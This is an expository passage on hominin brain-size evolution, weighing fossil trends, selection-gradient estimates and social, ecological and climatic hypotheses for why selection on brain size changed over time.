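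Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, also found acceleration, using a different method. They calculated the brain size expected for a primate of each hominin's body mass, and tested whether the excess over that size grew faster with time. It did, and they too thought this suggested positive feedback. Since they used species averages, the trend within species does not affect their result. But they compared only nine hominins, and the average body mass of *Paranthropus boisei* came from a single individual. Their analysis supports the acceleration but does not show whether selection or variation caused it.

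### A gradual trend or a series of bursts

The rise in average brain size among all hominins could have come from growth within lineages or from large-brained species replacing small-brained ones. Du, Zipkin and colleagues measured the contribution of each in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* (2018). In Lab Manager's *Brain Size of Human Ancestors Evolved Gradually Over 3 Million Years*, Du compares growth within lineages to making a football team heavier by sending the players to the gym, and species replacement to recruiting bigger players and dropping the smallest.

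Growth within lineages produced 64 percent of the trend if the fossils belong to many species, and 88 percent if they belong to fewer. The estimates differ partly because merging an early small-brained group and a later large-brained one into a single species turns a difference between species into growth within one. The same ambiguity affects the results of Püschel and colleagues, who assigned disputed skulls at random to one of the species proposed for them.

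Part of the rise in average hominin brain size came from small-brained side branches dying out. These extinctions raised the average without enlarging our ancestors' brains, so they do not reduce the selection needed in our own lineage, where brains still had to grow from australopith size to human size.

Across all hominins, the skulls best fit a gradual increase in brain size. Du and colleagues nevertheless concluded that selection probably occurred in short episodes, alternating with periods of no change or random drift. They compared the increase within lineages with a model of change from generation to generation, and found it too slow for continuous selection of the kind biologists observe today. They inferred that the episodes and the periods between them were too brief to distinguish in the fossil record.

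This inference holds only if selection on brains, whenever it acted, was about as strong as selection in living populations. Continuous but much weaker selection would leave the same gradual trend. Ben‐Dor and Barkai make a related point: larger fluctuations hide the effect of a small, persistent pressure over short periods, so it appears as a trend only over long ones. They have a stake in this reading because their theory, that hominins had to hunt ever smaller prey, requires a lasting pressure. Their statistical point is still sound, so irregular growth is weak evidence against constant selection.

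In a survey by the palaeontologist Hunt of 251 fossil trait series from 53 lineages, a model of directional change fitted best in only 5 percent of cases, or 13 percent with more sensitive methods. Hunt suggested that episodes of directional selection are rare or usually last less than about 10,000 years. Hominin brains grew on and off for two million years, much longer than such an episode.

Longer pauses are easier to detect than brief ones. Gingerich averaged the skulls within blocks of 100,000 years and tested every stretch of at least five blocks. He found four phases:

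| Years ago | Change in brain volume |
|---|---|
| 3.2 to 2.0 million | Little or none |
| 2.0 to 1.5 million | Growth |
| 1.5 to 0.7 million | Little or none |
| 700,000 to 10,000 | Growth |

The classification depends on the size of the time blocks. With blocks of 50,000 years, Gingerich could not distinguish the two growth phases from random change. With blocks of 200,000 years, the growth phases still stood out from random change, but the pauses looked random. Fitting a single line through the whole series makes all of it look directional. The turning points, near 2 million, 1.5 million and 700,000 years ago, stayed roughly the same, but the boundaries between phases are blurred. The series also treats skulls from several continents as one lineage, so a pause might reflect a change in where the surviving fossils come from.

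Other researchers date the pause slightly differently. In the older analyses that Diniz Filho (2019) cites, relative brain size changed little between 1.5 million and 500,000 years ago. The African pause that Tattersall and colleagues describe began earlier and ended about 900,000 years ago. All three accounts include the period from 1.5 million to 900,000 years ago, so a real pause then is fairly likely, even if some populations of *Homo erectus* kept gaining brain volume.

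Even the growth phases need not have involved strong selection. If all 11 standard deviations of growth happened in these two phases, which together lasted 1.2 million years, the average selection differential during them was 0.00046, which is 2.5 times the average for the whole period but still tiny. The pauses suggest that selection was not constant. The net selection gradient on brain volume was positive before and after a pause of several hundred thousand years, but close to zero during it unless the population had run out of heritable variation.

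### Selection in four transitions

Grabowski estimated selection gradients on brain and body size for four steps, from a chimpanzee-like ancestor to living humans. He solved Lande's equation for the gradients, using the changes in average brain and body size and the variation in living humans and chimpanzees.

Grabowski calls selection on brains "strong", even though the average per generation was very small, because the gradients cover each transition as a whole. For example, brain mass rose by 68 percent from *Australopithecus afarensis* to early *Homo erectus*. If we ignore body size and use the same variation as before, the gradients for all generations in that transition add up to about 100 on the proportional scale, where 1 counts as strong. Over 66,000 generations, that averages about 0.0016 per generation.

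Comparing the four transitions also requires dividing each change by the time it took. The table does this for Grabowski's average brain masses, using the midpoint of each species' date range and 5.9 million years ago for the split from chimpanzees. The last column assumes a standard deviation of 10 percent, a heritability of 0.5 and generations of 25 years, and it leaves out the genetic link between brain size and body size.

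| Transition | Brain mass (grams) | Change in brain | Change in body | Average *S* on brain size per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee-like ancestor to *Australopithecus afarensis* | 379 to 462 | +22% | −13% | 0.00004 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* to early *Homo erectus* | 462 to 775 | +68% | +30% | 0.00016 |
| Early *Homo erectus* to *Homo heidelbergensis* | 775 to 1,287 | +66% | +38% | 0.00019 |
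| *Homo heidelbergensis* to living humans | 1,287 to 1,299 | +1% | −18% | 0.00001 |

The jump between the first two rows is the best evidence here for a change in selection. If heritable variation was similar, net selection for larger brains was about four times as strong after *Australopithecus afarensis* as before it. Short intervals tend to show faster change, but these two periods are long enough that this explains little of the difference. The figure for the first row assumes that the ancestor had a brain like a living chimpanzee's, which Grabowski supports with the small brains of the earliest hominins. The second and third rows are nearly equal, which is consistent with constant selection pressure throughout the evolution of *Homo erectus* and its descendants, although each average includes at least part of a pause.

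The fall in the last row may be a sampling artefact. Its average for living humans comes from 662 brains weighed in the nineteenth century. In his reply to commentators, Grabowski uses a worldwide average of 1,398 grams, which raises the growth in brain size from 1 percent to 9 percent and the selection differential to 0.00012. If the transition ends with the *Homo sapiens* of 30,000 years ago, whose brains averaged about 1,500 cubic centimetres, the differential becomes 0.0003, the highest in the series. Whether selection seems to have collapsed or kept rising therefore depends on which humans are used as the endpoint. Simon Neubauer, one of the commentators, similarly objected that going straight from *Homo heidelbergensis* to living people skips the larger brains and bodies of early *Homo sapiens*.

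Accounting for the link between brain and body size changes the conclusions about selection on bodies more than those about selection on brains. Selection on brains alone could explain the larger bodies of early *Homo erectus*, whether Grabowski used the variation in living humans or in chimpanzees. When he used a purely genetic estimate from human twins, selection for larger brains increased body size so much that selection must also have acted against larger bodies. Only the step to *Homo heidelbergensis* required selection for larger bodies as well, and only without the twin estimate. In the last transition, selection for larger brains had to continue just to stop them from shrinking along with bodies.

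The result for *Homo erectus* depends on which species it descended from. *Australopithecus africanus* weighed about 30 kilograms, against 39 for *Australopithecus afarensis*. If *Homo erectus* descended from the lighter species, body mass rose by about 70 percent, and selection on brains could no longer explain the whole increase without the twin estimate. *Homo habilis* poses a similar problem because its brain averaged 652 grams, but the only two individuals with usable skeletons weighed about 33 kilograms. Grabowski left the species out because two skeletons are too few for a reliable average. If *Homo habilis* was that small and was an ancestor of *Homo erectus*, brains grew by about 40 percent before bodies grew at all.

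Larger bodies seem to explain only a small part of the increase in hominin brain size, although some researchers believe they led to it. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* suggests that larger brains may have resulted from larger bodies, which hominins could sustain once they managed resources better. Grabowski's reply reports that, across primates, brain size rises with body mass to the power of about 3/5. At that rate, the increase from 39 kilograms in *Australopithecus afarensis* to 58 in living humans would enlarge the brain by about 26 percent, but it tripled in size.

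### Did brains shrink after the Ice Age?

A decrease in brain size would be the clearest sign that selection on it changed. Montgomery, Capellini and colleagues (2010), in *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution*, traced the ancestry of 60 living and extinct primate species and found that brains usually grew but shrank along several branches.

In *Selection for smaller brains in Holocene human evolution*, Hawks (2011) argues that selection reduced brain size in our own species over the last 10,000 years. Average brain volume fell by 100 to 150 cubic centimetres in Europe, China, southern Africa and Australia. In the European record, which is the most detailed, men's brains averaged 1,567 cubic centimetres shortly before farming, 1,496 among early farmers, 1,452 in Roman times and 1,391 in recent centuries.

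People also became smaller after the Ice Age, and smaller bodies tend to have smaller brains, so Hawks tested whether selection on body size could explain the decline in brain size. Using the correlation between the two in living people, he calculated that each kilogram of body mass lost should shrink the brain by about 4.3 cubic centimetres. Body mass fell by less than 5 kilograms, enough to explain a loss of about 22 cubic centimetres, or between a seventh and a fifth of the decline. A loss of 150 cubic centimetres would have required bodies to shrink by 34 kilograms. European height hardly changed over the last 4,000 to 6,000 years, while brains shrank by about 100 cubic centimetres. *Shrunken Social Brains?* also describes the reduction in brain size as larger than smaller bodies would predict.

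Hawks thinks drift is very unlikely, because the change was fast and the farming populations were large and growing. He also considers poor childhood nutrition a weak explanation, since the brain reaches 90 percent of its adult size early and most of the variation in brain size among living people is inherited. That leaves selection for smaller brains, or for something closely linked to them. Early farmers' poor diets may have favoured brains that used less energy, provided they worked as well. Selection may also have favoured compact brains because their connections are shorter.

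If the decline was genetic, the selection behind it was much stronger than the long-term average. A fall of one standard deviation in 400 generations requires a selection differential of about 0.005 against large brains, nearly 30 times the average while brains tripled in size. But Gingerich's rule predicts change roughly 60 times as fast over 400 generations as over 120,000. Similar episodes of selection for or against large brains could have happened many times earlier without leaving a trace in the skulls.

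The evidence for the decline is patchy. Many of the European estimates come from measuring the outside of the skull and correcting for the thickness of the bone. If the bone is 5 millimetres thinner all round than assumed, a skull of typical size holds about 180 cubic centimetres more than estimated, which is more than the whole supposed decline. The southern African comparison includes only 12 early skulls. A long series from ancient Nubia, in north-east Africa, shows no steady decrease in the size of the braincase.

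Researchers also disagree about the size and timing of the decline. Jeremy DeSilva, in a comment on Grabowski's paper, put the loss at nearly 20 percent since a peak about 30,000 years ago, roughly twice what Hawks found over a shorter period. In 2021 DeSilva and colleagues looked for points where the trend in brain size changed, and dated the decrease to the last few thousand years. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski replied in 2022 that a more suitable sample of skulls shows no recent decrease, and that brain size has been stable since *Homo sapiens* appeared. The computer model of González-Forero and Gómez-Robles supports neither side, because it produces a decrease of only about 20 grams, beginning around 180,000 years ago.

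Hawks and DeSilva's work suggests that selection began to favor smaller brains after the Ice Age. Villmoare and Grabowski's work suggests that there has been almost no directional selection on brain volume for as long as our species has existed, which conflicts with the steep growth that Püschel and colleagues found within *Homo sapiens*. On either account, selection was no longer enlarging brains by the time people began to farm.

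## Social competition and the size of groups

Skulls show how fast brain size increased during human evolution, but not why larger brains were an advantage. Many researchers think that hominins needed them mainly to deal with one another. This idea has two versions, which predict different histories of selection.

The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis is that minds evolved to outwit other minds and to form alliances with them. It shares its name with a 1988 book edited by the psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten. The social brain hypothesis is that larger groups need larger brains, because each animal has more relationships to keep track of. Dunbar (1998) noted in *The Social Brain Hypothesis* that researchers increasingly preferred the name "social brain hypothesis" for both ideas. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* treats them as separate, partly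 because the chance to exploit one another does not explain why primates live in close-knit groups.

### Outwitting companions

In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) was puzzled that apes solve hard reasoning problems in laboratories, yet he had never heard of a wild chimpanzee using its full reasoning ability on a practical problem. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains had plenty of food, few predators and little to do except eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees use a tricky technique to fish termites out of a mound with a probe, but they learn it by trial and error or by copying. A scientist who tried it found no way to tell in advance which probe would work best or how to move it.

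Humphrey concluded that beyond a fairly low level, extra intelligence stops helping animals solve practical problems. Once an animal knows a technique, being cleverer adds little. Companions are harder to deal with because they react to what the animal does. He compared social life to chess, in which a player has to consider several possible moves, the replies to each, and the replies to those.

The opponents also belong to the same breeding population. If individuals who outwit their companions leave more offspring, the next generation inherits a little more of that ability, and its members face cleverer opponents than their parents did. Humphrey called this a ratchet. It is an arms race, in which each side's improvement means the other needs more ability to compete.

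Humphrey did not expect social competition to keep raising intelligence forever. An animal that spends all morning socialising must be at least twice as productive in the afternoon. The chimpanzees at Gombe, in Tanzania, become less sociable in years of poor harvest, and Humphrey guessed that they could not spare the time. He thought complex societies could develop only where better techniques saved enough labour to leave time for social manoeuvring, as on the African savanna. Even there, he thought the process would probably end when social disputes took too long to resolve.

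His evidence was mostly anecdotal, as he admitted. Wolves seemed to have complex societies without matching intelligence, while orang-utans seemed intelligent without having complex societies. Later researchers found that primates deceive one another more often in species with a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles reasoning, even after allowing for how much observers had studied each species. But Dunbar notes that simple learning could explain almost all the reported deceptions, so their number may be a poor measure of how well primates understand other minds.

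### Keeping track of a group

The best-known evidence for the social brain hypothesis comes from Dunbar, in *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992). He compared the size of the neocortex with group size and with several features of each primate's way of life. Group size was related to the relative size of the neocortex, but the ecological features were not. Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, gives the equation for 36 genera, or groups of closely related species:

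log *N* = 0.093 + 3.389 log *C*

Here *N* is the average group size and *C* is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. The ratio accounts for 76 percent of the variation in group size. A group twice as large goes with a ratio only 23 percent higher.

The human ratio is 4.1, which gives a predicted group size of 148 people, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 100 to 231. The figure, usually rounded to 150, is known as Dunbar's number. In nine traditional societies with good census data, villages and clans averaged 148 people. But societies of this kind also formed camps of about 38 people and tribes of about 1,150. Dunbar looked for any level of grouping that matched the prediction, which made a match more likely than if he had chosen the level in advance.

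Related species tend to resemble each other because they share ancestors, so they are not fully independent evidence. When Dunbar allowed for this in 24 species of monkeys, apes and humans, the neocortex ratio accounted for only 40 percent of the variation in group size. In *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021) predicted human group size again with newer data and two statistical methods. One method gave average groups of 69 to 109 people and the other 16 to 42. Together, the confidence intervals ranged from 2 to 520. They concluded that nobody can derive a limit on human group size this way.

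Brain size and group size can be associated across primates even if the prediction for one species is vague, but that association also depends on the choice of data and method. In *Whatever you want*, a reanalysis of studies of primate brains, the *p*-value for the number of males in a group ranged from 0.04 to 0.78, depending on which other variables the model included. The number of females stayed significant throughout. Some researchers also find that diet predicts brain size better than group size does.

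Even if the association is real, it doesn't explain what made groups larger. Dunbar attributes this to habitat, which determines how large a group animals need. Their brains then evolve to cope with groups of that size. On this account, selection on hominin brains would have changed over time with the size of hominin groups.

### How long the reward lasts

Suppose hominin groups grew from 50 members to 150 and then stopped growing. By Dunbar's equation, the neocortex ratio they needed would have risen by 38 percent. Selection for a larger neocortex would have faded as brains approached that ratio. Selection could have stayed roughly constant for two million years only if groups kept growing at a steady rate.

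Groups are unlikely to have grown steadily if the way they held together changed. Monkeys and apes maintain their friendships by grooming each other's fur, and those in larger groups spend more time on it. Dunbar argues that groups as large as human ones would need an intolerable amount of grooming, and that language evolved as a more efficient way to bond. Groups may therefore have stayed near the limit set by grooming until language developed, then grown quickly. In that case, selection for intelligence would have risen suddenly and faded once groups settled at their new size.

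Fossils do not preserve group sizes. Researchers can estimate the neocortex ratio from total brain volume, and group size from that ratio, but the estimated group size then rises whenever brain volume does. These estimates therefore cannot be used to test whether larger groups caused brains to grow.

In an arms race, the advantage of being slightly cleverer than one's rivals need not shrink as everyone becomes cleverer. Suppose the outcome of a contest depends only on the difference between two individuals' scores for social skill. Someone with a score of 11 then beats a rival with 10 as often as someone with 101 beats a rival with 100. If winning always brings the same proportional gain in offspring, the selection gradient stays constant.

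This would make selection persistent, but not stronger. If the outcome depends on the difference in points between competitors, an arms race keeps selection constant over time, as the simplest form of Yudkowsky's argument requires. If the outcome depends on the percentage difference instead, a one-point lead matters only about a tenth as much when everyone scores about 100 as when everyone scores about 10, so the selection gradient per point falls as minds improve.

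For selection to strengthen, something else must also change. Winners might start leaving more offspring, or contests that once depended on strength might come to depend on cleverness. A given increase in brain size might also become more useful, for example because there is more to learn.

### A model of runaway intelligence

Gavrilets and Vose, in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (2006), built a computer simulation of an arms race in which brains become more useful in this way. They simulated populations of 50 to 150 individuals, in which males use learned social strategies to compete for mates. The genes control two traits: learning ability and cerebral capacity, which is the number of strategies a brain can hold. The simulation repeats the following steps:

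1. Males occasionally invent strategies. Each strategy has a value in contests and a level of complexity, and the more valuable ones tend to be more complex.
2. Males learn strategies from others. They learn faster if they have more learning ability, if the strategy is simple, and if many others already know it. Learning slows as a brain fills up.
3. Males compete. The values of all the strategies a male knows add up to his score, and his chance of beating a rival depends on the difference between their scores. Strategies that both males know cancel out.
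4. Males who win more contests father more offspring. In the default version, a male who wins every contest fathers ten times as many as one who wins half of them.
5. The offspring inherit their parents' genes, with rare mutations. Those with larger brains are less likely to survive to adulthood.

Competition in the model is intense. If *d* is the difference between two males' scores, the male with the higher score wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−0.5*d*)). An average strategy is worth half a point, so a male who knows two that his otherwise equal rivals don't know is one point ahead and wins 62 percent of his contests. In the default version, he fathers about twice as many offspring as each rival.

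Every run began with no learning ability and no cerebral capacity. The populations then went through three phases:

| Phase | Typical length in generations | What happens | Net selection on brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 5,000–25,000 | Inventions die out without spreading | Against larger brains |
| Explosive | 5,000–10,000 | Strategies, capacity and learning ability increase together | For larger brains |
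| Saturation | Until the run ends | Brains stop growing | Close to zero |

The dormant phase lasts so long because the ability to learn strategies and the capacity to hold them are useless without each other. A male with only one of them gains nothing, and his larger brain lowers his chance of survival. The explosion begins only when mutations for both traits happen to last long enough in the same population for males to start learning from each other. In a population of 100 with 16 genes for each trait, a relevant mutation appears only about once every 16 generations. Larger populations have more mutations and leave the dormant phase sooner.

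Once males can learn from each other, a better brain lets a male learn more strategies. Each male who learns a strategy also makes that strategy easier for the others to learn. The benefit of a better brain therefore grows with the stock of strategies available to learn, even though the rule for winning contests stays the same. This feedback depends as much on learning as on rivalry, and *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* suggests that the simulation could equally be a model of culture.

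The average strategy becomes less complex during the explosion because simple strategies spread faster, even though complex ones help a male more. The males end up with brains that hold many simple strategies, whereas the usual account predicts increasingly subtle scheming.

Rising costs help to end the explosion. If *a* is learning ability on a scale from 0 to 1, and *k* is cerebral capacity as a fraction of its maximum, the chance of surviving to adulthood is:

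*v* = *e*^(−(*a*² + *k*²)/8)

Because the formula squares the traits, the first small increases in them add almost no deaths, and later increases add progressively more. In one set of runs, learning ability levelled off at 0.33 and capacity at 85 percent of its maximum. At those levels, the formula implies that about 10 percent of the young died because of their brains.

However, brains stop growing in the model partly because Gavrilets and Vose capped capacity in advance, at 16, 32 or 64 strategies. The explosion lasted until capacity had risen about as far as it could. Learning ability, by contrast, stopped well short of its maximum, at the point where the reduction in survival balanced the gain in matings.

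In this model, the reproductive advantage of the most successful male had little effect on how large brains became. Brain capacity reached 57 strategies out of 64 when he could father 20 times as many offspring as an average male, and still reached 47.5 when he could father only 5 times as many. The final brain size in the model is therefore a poor guide to how intense the competition was.

At 25 years per generation, the explosive phase lasts between 125,000 and 250,000 years. Gavrilets and Vose believed that human brains had also grown over a couple of hundred thousand years. But the fossils show growth on and off for two million years, and the later of Gingerich's two growth phases alone lasted nearly 700,000 years. Either the explosive phase accounts for only part of the growth, or real competition worked much more slowly than in the model.

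The dormant phase is also hard to match to the fossils. Living chimpanzees copy techniques from each other, so hominins probably inherited some ability to learn socially. Gavrilets and Vose warn against applying the model directly to human history, but it makes the argument precise by showing that a fixed contest rule can produce selection that rises and then falls, provided that strategies spread by learning and the drawbacks of larger brains grow with brain size.

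### When other hominins became the main danger

Other social animals have rivals too, so rivalry alone does not explain why only hominins evolved such large brains. In 1989 the biologist Richard Alexander proposed ecological dominance as the answer, and Flinn, Geary and Ward (2005) developed the idea in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races*. They call a species ecologically dominant when its own members matter more to its evolution than climate, predators and food shortages do. A species can thrive without being dominant in this sense, as cold viruses do, because outside forces mostly shape their evolution.

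In most species, outside pressures stop arms races between members of the same species. Male guppies with larger and more colourful tails attract more females, but they also attract more predators. Hominins may have escaped many such limits through tools, weapons and cooperation, which would have left other hominins, and especially their alliances, as the main remaining problem. Flinn and colleagues doubt that hominin groups were larger than those of other apes, so their explanation relies on relationships becoming more complicated rather than more numerous. Even if food limited a group's size, the group could still join with others against a common enemy.

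Selection for intelligence could then strengthen through feedback. As hominins mastered their environment, more of them survived and they competed harder with one another. This competition favoured more intelligent hominins, who mastered the environment further. Selection for intelligence would have risen as selection for coping with predators and hunger declined, as in the hypothetical species that comes to rely on its brain instead of its teeth.

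If a shift of this kind took social skill from a tenth of a fixed total of selection to all of it, the gradient on social skill would grow only about threefold, as with Reed and colleagues' ten traits. Ecological dominance could therefore increase selection on social skill substantially, but not indefinitely unless competition also increased the total.

Flinn and colleagues nevertheless claim that increasingly complex social life has no inherent limits, which is hard to accept. Even without predators, a brain needs energy and a large head is difficult to deliver, and Humphrey's point about time applies to hominins as well as to chimpanzees.

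They predict that signs of mastery over the environment should appear before or alongside larger brains. The timing roughly fits *Homo erectus*. By about 1.8 million years ago, its jaws and teeth were smaller than those of australopithecines, and it seems to have eaten more meat and used tools more regularly. Hominins had also spread from Africa to Georgia by 1.7 million years ago. Later advances in hunting, such as spears by 400,000 years ago, brought no matching jumps in brain size. If the weather had been the main challenge, brains might have been larger in harsher climates, but they were not clearly larger there.

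But better food and tools also fit the theory that hunting drove brain growth, as Flinn and colleagues accept. The pause in brain growth is a problem for their theory too, because they describe a steady increase until 50,000 years ago, whereas Gingerich found little change between 1.5 million and 700,000 years ago. Nothing suggests that hominins lost their mastery of the environment during that time. Either competition stopped favouring larger brains for a while, or the disadvantages of a larger brain cancelled the advantages.

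In 2009 Bailey and Geary compared social and environmental explanations using 175 hominin skulls from between 1.9 million and 10,000 years ago. For each site, they recorded the latitude, average temperature, temperature variation over the year, and how common harmful parasites were. They also included two measures of how variable the climate was when the individual lived, and an indirect measure of population density. Density, past climate variability and yearly temperature variation each helped to predict brain volume when the other variables were held constant. Density explained the most variation on its own. They concluded that several pressures had acted on the brain and that social competition was the most important.

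That conclusion depends heavily on the density measure, and nobody can count the people who lived in a region half a million years ago. Populations and brains probably both grew over the long run, and two things that grow over the same period will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Bigger brains could also have led to denser populations, since cleverer hominins could feed more people. Even an accurate count would not measure competition directly, because people in denser populations also have more companions to learn from and cooperate with. The result is therefore only weak evidence for stronger social selection in later hominins.

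### Must an arms race intensify?

Cooperation can start an arms race in intelligence. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, simulated individuals with artificial neural networks for brains, facing dilemmas about whether to cooperate. Selection favoured greater cognitive ability, and the presence of intelligent strategies led to selection for still greater intelligence in others. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, found another reason for rivalry to continue, which is that cheats benefit from hiding their past behaviour when individuals cooperate only with partners who have behaved well.

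Punishment can remove that benefit. Suppose an undetected cheat leaves 10 percent more offspring than an honest individual, and a punished one leaves 30 percent fewer. Cheats leave more offspring than honest individuals, on average, only if companions catch fewer than one cheat in four. If companions catch half, a slightly better deceiver who is caught 45 percent of the time still does worse than an honest individual, so selection for small improvements in deception stops. Even a much better deceiver, caught 20 percent of the time, would gain only 2 percent.

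Alliances can also change how much winners gain. Dunbar reports, from data on 11 species, that high rank gives males a smaller mating advantage in species with a larger neocortex. He thinks low-ranking males in these species use alliances and female preferences to mate despite stronger rivals. If so, mating success would depend more on cleverness and less on strength. But if alliances also spread matings more evenly among males, the most skilful schemers would gain less, and selection for scheming would weaken.

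The skills that decide contests may also change. *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution*, which develops Alexander's theory, lists language, coalition building and an aptitude for culture among the abilities hominins competed in. Selection could have shifted from one of these to another while the gradient on overall cognition stayed about the same.

Finally, if each further increase in brain size has greater drawbacks than the last, net selection for larger brains weakens even if rivals remain equally dangerous. If heritable variation stayed the same, brain size would then increase more slowly. Hominin brain size shows no such slowdown between *Australopithecus* and the late Ice Age. If rivalry was the main cause of the increase, then the benefits of competing successfully grew, the drawbacks of a larger brain stayed small, or later populations had more heritable variation.

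## Food, tools and changing climates

Other explanations of the human brain start from the physical environment rather than social life. *The lemur baseline* describes the usual version, the ecological intelligence hypothesis, which holds that large brains evolved for remembering where and when food is available, or for extracting food that is hard to reach. Hunting and unstable climates may also have favoured intelligence. Buried roots do not become harder to find as hominins become cleverer, so this kind of selection lasts only if something else keeps making the problem harder.

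### A problem that foragers can master

A formula from a model of brain evolution shows how selection changes as foragers improve. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, give each individual a competence, *C*, and each task a difficulty, *D*. The share of attempts that succeed is:

*s* = *C* / (*C* + *D*)

In one version of the model, competence grows exponentially with skill, *x*, so that *C* = *e*^(*gx*), where *g* measures how much skill matters. Suppose, as a simplification, that the number of offspring is proportional to the food an individual gets. The selection gradient on skill is then:

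β = *g*(1 − *s*)

The selection gradient depends on how much food the foragers still miss. If *g* is 0.1, an extra unit of skill raises fitness by 9 percent when one attempt in ten succeeds, by 5 percent when half succeed, and by 0.5 percent when 95 percent succeed. Selection stays nearly level while foragers miss most of the food, then falls towards zero as they miss less. Because a larger brain uses more energy, brain size would stop increasing before foragers succeeded at every attempt.

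Remembering where fruit grows is a problem of this kind, because a forest's fruit trees are about as hard to find in one generation as in the next. If a lineage started eating fruit, selection for intelligence would stay constant for a while and then weaken. Chimpanzees eat mostly fruit, and the common ancestor we share with them probably did too. Finding fruit therefore can't explain why hominin brains began to grow about two million years ago, unless food had become harder to find by then.

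A move to harder food strengthens selection for intelligence again. Suppose woodland dries out and hominins who succeeded in 95 percent of their attempts to get food turn to deeply buried tubers, where they succeed in 30 percent. The selection gradient jumps from 0.005 to 0.07, then falls again as they master the new food. Several such moves would produce repeated jumps in selection, with a decline after each one if the moves were far apart.

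Selection stays constant only if difficulty grows exactly as fast as skill. With *g* at 0.1, food must become about 10.5 percent harder to get for every unit of skill that hominins gain. Rivalry keeps the two matched automatically, because rivals improve together. An ecological explanation of constant selection needs an environmental process that also makes difficulty keep pace with skill.

### Tools and prey

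The savanna hypothesis attributes upright walking and tool use to the spread of grassland in Africa. Ben‐Dor and Barkai point out that the grassland began to spread millions of years before the main growth in brain size, so its spread alone cannot explain that growth.

Tools can strengthen or weaken selection for intelligence. A sharp flake makes an existing task, cutting meat from a carcass, easier. But tools also give hominins access to new foods, and hominins have to learn to make the tools. If every child could copy a new tool, cleverer hominins would soon lose any advantage it gave them. Tools can therefore sustain selection for intelligence only if making or using them becomes steadily harder.

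Archaeologists can estimate how hard a tool was to make by counting the steps involved. According to Ben-Dor and Barkai, the count stayed almost flat until about 600,000 years ago and then rose. The second of Gingerich's two phases of brain growth began close to that time, about 700,000 years ago. But brains also grew between 2 million and 1.5 million years ago, when the number of steps barely changed. Toolmaking may have been a reason for the later growth, which would make selection stepped rather than constant. The record is also consistent with larger brains coming first and making elaborate tools possible.

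Skilled foraging may also have favoured longer childhoods. In embodied capital theory, a long childhood gives people time to learn difficult ways of getting food, and the extra food they later produce supports longer childhoods. But this feedback is limited, because for any fixed relationship between learning and food there is a best length of childhood, and selection for longer childhoods weakens as the population approaches it. Ben-Dor and Barkai make this objection and add that the theory does not explain why the relationship should keep changing.

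Their own explanation is that hominins depleted the largest animals by hunting, which left later generations with smaller prey that were harder to catch. Success in one generation would have made hunting harder for the next, much as clever rivals make competition harder. Extinction cannot be reversed, so the difficulty would have kept rising. Depending on how quickly large prey disappeared, selection for intelligence could have been steady or rising for two million years.

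Testing this requires separating the effects of hunting on prey size from those of climate. Ben-Dor and Barkai accept that a change in a region's tools without an earlier decline in prey size would be evidence against their theory. As evidence that hominins responded by foraging further, they report that the greatest distances over which hominins moved stone rose from local journeys to several hundred kilometres by the last glacial peak. Searching further for prey would produce this pattern, but so would exchanging stone between groups. The pause in brain growth is also difficult to reconcile with the theory. They suggest that other pressures can mask the effect of declining prey size, or that the pressure from this decline may sometimes stop. However, this makes the theory compatible with almost any series of skulls unless the prey record independently shows which happened.

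### Unstable climates

A changing climate can make old solutions useless. The palaeoanthropologist Richard Potts proposed, in his theory of variability selection, that large environmental swings favoured hominins who could cope with many different conditions over those well adapted to one. *A Spring Forward for Hominin Evolution in East Africa* summarises the theory and a later variation, in which deep lakes in the East African Rift repeatedly appeared and disappeared. Intelligence would help if it let individuals switch foods, find new water sources or invent ways of surviving unfamiliar weather.

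Some climatic explanations do not depend on instability. *A synthesis of the theories and concepts of early human evolution* contrasts variability selection with the aridity hypothesis, in which new species arise mainly during dry periods when food is scarce. It also describes the turnover pulse hypothesis, in which environmental change affects specialist species more than generalists. Both hypotheses could explain when new species appeared without requiring continuous selection for intelligence.

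Variability selection predicts that selection for intelligence came in pulses. *Pleistocene climate variability in eastern Africa influenced hominin evolution* describes a climate record of the last 620,000 years, in which stable, humid periods lasted from tens of thousands of years to more than 100,000. Shorter episodes of drought and rapid change, lasting thousands or tens of thousands of years, separated these periods. If flexibility mattered mainly in the unstable episodes, selection for larger brains could have been strong then and absent or reversed in the stable periods.

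Suppose 10,000 unstable years alternate with 50,000 calm ones, and generations last 25 years. The proportional selection gradient on brain size is 0.02 during the 400 unstable generations and −0.002 during the 2,000 calm ones, because in calm periods a large brain still needs extra food but brings less advantage. The average gradient is about 0.0017, close to the 0.0018 that would triple brain size in 3 million years. Skull measurements averaged over blocks of 100,000 years could show smooth growth even though selection kept changing direction.

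Potts also argued that the swings became larger over time, which would make later pulses stronger. He and Tyler Faith identified eight periods of high variability in the last five million years. At Olorgesailie in Kenya, a sharp rise in variability between 400,000 and 320,000 years ago coincided with a change from large hand axes to the more varied tools of the Middle Stone Age.

Ben-Dor and Barkai object that brains grew over time instead of growing and shrinking as the climate alternated between high and low variability. But if larger brains make animals more flexible, larger swings favour larger brains whichever way the climate changes. Brains also need not shrink much in stable periods if selection against large brains is weak. A stronger objection is that other African mammals lived through the same swings without evolving human-like brains. Potts answers that hominins already walked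 upright and ate many foods, but then climate explains the growth only in combination with those earlier traits.

#### A test on fossil skulls

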